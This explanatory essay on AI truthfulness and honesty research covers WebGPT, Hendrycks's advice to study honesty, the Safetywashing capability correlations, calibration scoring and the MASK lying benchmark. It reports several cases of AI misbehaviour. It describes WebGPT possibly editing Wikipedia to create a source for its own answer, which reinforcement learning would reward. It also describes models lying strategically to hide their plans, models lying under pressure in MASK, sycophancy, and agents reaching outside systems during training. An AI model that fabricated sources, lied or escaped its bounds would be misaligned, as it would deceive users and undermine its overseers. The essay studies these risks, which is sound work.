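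Nakano and colleagues discussed the same risk in the WebGPT paper. They judged it to be very low for WebGPT, which could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. If the model had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and reinforcement learning would probably have reinforced this behaviour if the model had discovered it. The researchers argued that the burden of proof for allowing web access should rise with a model's capability, even during training, and suggested tripwire tests to catch bad behaviour early. In 2026, developers paused some training of tool-using models after agents had reached outside systems.

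### Does "negligent" separate alignment from ability?

Hilton used Evans and colleagues' term "negligent falsehoods" for failures of alignment, in which a model makes a false statement it could have avoided. Many other falsehoods are failures of ability, since anyone can get a false answer from a model by asking about things it has never learned.

Hilton admitted that negligence is harder to identify than falsehood, and accepted some work on capabilities that improve truthfulness, as long as they didn't become the main focus. Hilton's example was retrieval, because it gave WebGPT's raters references to check.

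The World Cup question shows where the distinction works. Suppose a model names Virgil van Dijk as the scorer instead of Wout Weghorst.

| What the model had | Negligent? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The right name in its parameters | Yes | Report the name |
| No name, but a sign that it lacked one | Yes | Abstain |
| No name and no such sign | No | Teach it more facts, or better self-knowledge |
| No name and no such sign, but a search tool | Yes | Search |

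The distinction works well for abstention, because the first two remedies use what the model already has, but it works badly for search. In the last two rows, the same model gives the same false answer, but the mistake counts as negligent only when the model has the tool. Each new capability makes more falsehoods avoidable, so a developer who promises to eliminate negligent falsehoods has to keep up with the latest tools.

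A developer could avoid this by having the model abstain more often, but Hilton also required a truthful model to be useful and competitive, and a model that abstains where its rivals look up the answer is neither. Together, the three requirements lead even a developer who cares only about alignment to add search.

### The advice to work on honesty instead

In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a list of research topics for reducing existential risk, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author proposed work on honesty alone rather than on truthfulness as a whole. They held that truthfulness usually combines accuracy, calibration and honesty, and that improving accuracy improves general capability. They left accuracy out to avoid "capabilities externalities", meaning gains in general capability that come as a side effect of safety work, and dealt with calibration separately.

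They worried mainly that a model that can lie strategically could hide its plans until people could no longer stop it. More factual knowledge would not prevent this. They saw little evidence that honesty improves with capability, and expected that lying might become a better strategy for models that are good at it.

Hendrycks and his co-author conceded that honesty research has side effects too. A tool that detects lies by reading a model's internal activity might also make the model more capable by uncovering knowledge it doesn't normally use. They suggested studying how a model represents truth rather than extracting its knowledge. They also acknowledged that lie-detection tools were fragile and that experimenters had mostly got models to lie in contrived situations.

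A reader replied in the comments that truthfulness has safety benefits of its own. Truthful models could counter automated propaganda. They could also help people supervise more capable systems, because some proposed supervision methods, such as debate between models, depend on checking whether claims are true. The reader agreed that honesty was the safer direction for most researchers, but supported some work on truthfulness if it was done cautiously enough.

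The two camps overlapped. John Schulman of the WebGPT team had co-written an earlier list of safety problems with Hendrycks. Evans took advice from both Hilton and Hendrycks on the call for research on truthful and honest AI. The call was for methods that preserve a model's performance on other tests. The two camps disagreed mostly about how much extra capability was acceptable in exchange for a safety benefit.

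### Do truthfulness scores measure capability?

Hendrycks later helped to test the advice with data. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave 26 chat models and 27 pretrained ones 12 tests of general ability, such as maths problems and exam questions. They put the results in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same mean and spread. They then found the weighting of the tests that separated the models most, which is the first principal component, *PC*<sub>1</sub>, and used it to give each model *i* a single score:

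$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

For the chat models, this component accounted for about 71% of the variation in test results. The models' ranking on each safety test was then compared with their capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated and −100% means they are reversed. For calibration, the comparison was with accuracy on the same exam questions.

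| Safety measure | Compared with | Chat models | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Capability score | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Capability score | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Calibration on MMLU, RMS error | Accuracy on MMLU | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Calibration on MMLU, Brier score | Accuracy on MMLU | 95.5% | 98.6% |

Among the chat models, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. TruthfulQA was therefore more closely tied to general capability than capability tests typically were to each other. A company could train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and present it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's opinion, got worse as models became more capable.

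The correlation between a test's scores and general capability can change. When TruthfulQA came out in 2021, larger models did worse on it because they had absorbed more popular misconceptions. By 2024, the strongest models did best. A researcher who had chosen the test because scale didn't improve scores would no longer have had that reason to use it.

These correlations show that capable models tend to give fewer false answers on this test. The argument against truthfulness research also depends on a claim they don't support, that training a model to avoid false statements makes it better at maths or programming. TruthRL, for example, made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful without adding knowledge. Search does add capability, but the evidence comes from experiments with and without a search tool rather than from rankings of models.

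### Why the calibration measure changes the answer

The last two rows of the table describe the same property and give opposite answers. Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score in two:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a_c - c)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[a_c(1-a_c)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *a<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The RMS (root mean square) calibration error is the square root of the first term. The second term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence becomes no more honest. Three hypothetical models show the effect.

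| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Refinement | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% confident | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% confident on half (90% right), 30% on half (30% right) | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Always 100% confident | 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The bottom model claims certainty it doesn't have, yet it has the best Brier score because it knows more. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend the RMS error for comparing models. This removes most of the influence of capability, but it also removes something that honesty training needs. The top two models have the same accuracy and the same RMS error of zero, although only the second can tell its likely errors from its likely successes. The refinement term registers the difference:

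$$\text{refinement} = a(1-a) - \text{Var}(a_c)$$

The first part depends only on overall accuracy, *a*. The second, discrimination, is larger when the model's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. For the middle model it is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. Dropping the whole refinement term removes both parts. A better test of self-knowledge would report the RMS error together with the AUROC, which doesn't reward a model just for having more right answers. *Safetywashing* gives no correlation for the AUROC, so its results don't show whether useful self-knowledge increases with capability.

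### MASK: lying without being wrong

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy. Its 1,500 scenarios give a model a reason to state something false. For example, a prompt might call for a grant proposal or press statement that would benefit from an invented figure. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with extra questions for yes-or-no facts, to find out what it believes. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent belief. Accuracy depends only on whether the belief is true.

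Of ten widely used models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of scenarios, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

Part of that second figure may come from the scoring. A model can't count as lying about a fact if it has no consistent belief about it, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models had consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each lie in 40% of the scenarios where they have a consistent belief. If the small model has such beliefs in 50 of 100 scenarios, it tells 20 lies and scores 80% for honesty. If the large model has them in 90, it tells 36 lies and scores 64%, which is lower only because it has more beliefs to contradict.

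Honesty can also improve while a model's knowledge stays the same. Instructing Llama 2 7B to be honest and truthful raised its honesty by 12.2 percentage points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports larger gains from adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes. Three versions of the method raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. Scores also vary widely between models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for Code World Model, which was built for programming, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

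This is good evidence for Hendrycks's claim that researchers can work on honesty without adding knowledge. But MASK covers only one part of honesty. A model that bluffs about a fact it never learned has no belief to contradict, so MASK doesn't count the bluff as a lie. The results are weak evidence on whether models can learn to recognise their own ignorance without becoming more capable.

### How far to trust the correlations

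Hendrycks is an author of the 2022 advice, *Safetywashing* and the MASK paper, so independent checks are useful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Like *Safetywashing*, it found that some supposed safety tests, including several on ethics and bias, are more closely related to capability tests than to one another. Honesty was not one of its seven safety categories.

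They also found that tests scored by a language model tended to rank models similarly, whatever the tests were meant to measure, and that this shared format predicted the similarity between tests better than a shared subject did. *Safetywashing* used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a format common among capability tests, while MASK uses a language model to interpret free-form replies. Some of the gap between the TruthfulQA and MASK results could therefore come from the format rather than from the difference between truthfulness and honesty.

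Correlations from small samples can also be unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), one safety score's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 across nine models to 0.16 across twenty. *Safetywashing* and the MASK paper each used more than twenty models, but models from the same family aren't fully independent.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured how much training computation it takes to correct a fault in models of different sizes. For false answers, the computation needed was proportional to *N*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters, so a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters would need about 22% less than one with 0.5 billion. For sycophancy, the estimate was *N*<sup>0.89</sup>, or about 83 times as much for the larger model, though the exponent was too uncertain to show whether the computation grows more slowly than model size. The study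 is a single-author pilot that used two-choice questions, and its result for false answers was much weaker when the goal was a fixed reduction from each model's starting error rate. It still gives some reason to think that scale helps more with correcting false answers than with correcting sycophancy.

### What would have happened anyway?

Safety concerns helped start WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues credit Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, both alignment researchers, with suggesting the project. A purely commercial project might have left out the references that WebGPT gives for its answers.

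Most of the technical parts already existed, however. Researchers had been training programs to operate web browsers since at least 2017. In 2019, Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to search and scroll through a document, and proposed extending this to the web. In 2020, RAG and Google's REALM combined language models with document retrieval. In 2021, Adolphs and colleagues trained a system to send a series of search queries. Google's LaMDA used a retrieval tool soon after WebGPT. With this much activity and clear commercial demand, some company would very probably have connected a chatbot to the web within a few years.

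A defender of WebGPT has to make the same assumption about how distinctive its methods were when counting its benefits as when counting its harms. If others would soon have built the same thing, WebGPT did little to speed up capabilities, but it also did little for safety that wouldn't have happened anyway. If its emphasis on human feedback was unusual, as Hilton argued, the project mattered more for safety, but it may also have given companies a technique that improved their products.

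It is probably impossible to know how much honesty research has advanced general capabilities. Researchers can measure how much a search tool helps a model by removing it, but they can't find out when OpenAI or Google would have built something similar to WebGPT if it had never existed. Internal company records might show why managers approved a project, but not what rivals would have done without its example or how much investment came from the hope of more reliable answers.

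*What's important in AI for epistemics*, an essay on how AI could help people form accurate beliefs, recommends that researchers choose problems that more computing power won't solve by default, and Ren and colleagues give similar advice. Factual accuracy is a poor choice by this standard, because it rises with scale and companies already pay for it. Teaching models to abstain when they don't know the answer is a better one, because open models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience didn't consistently fall with size.
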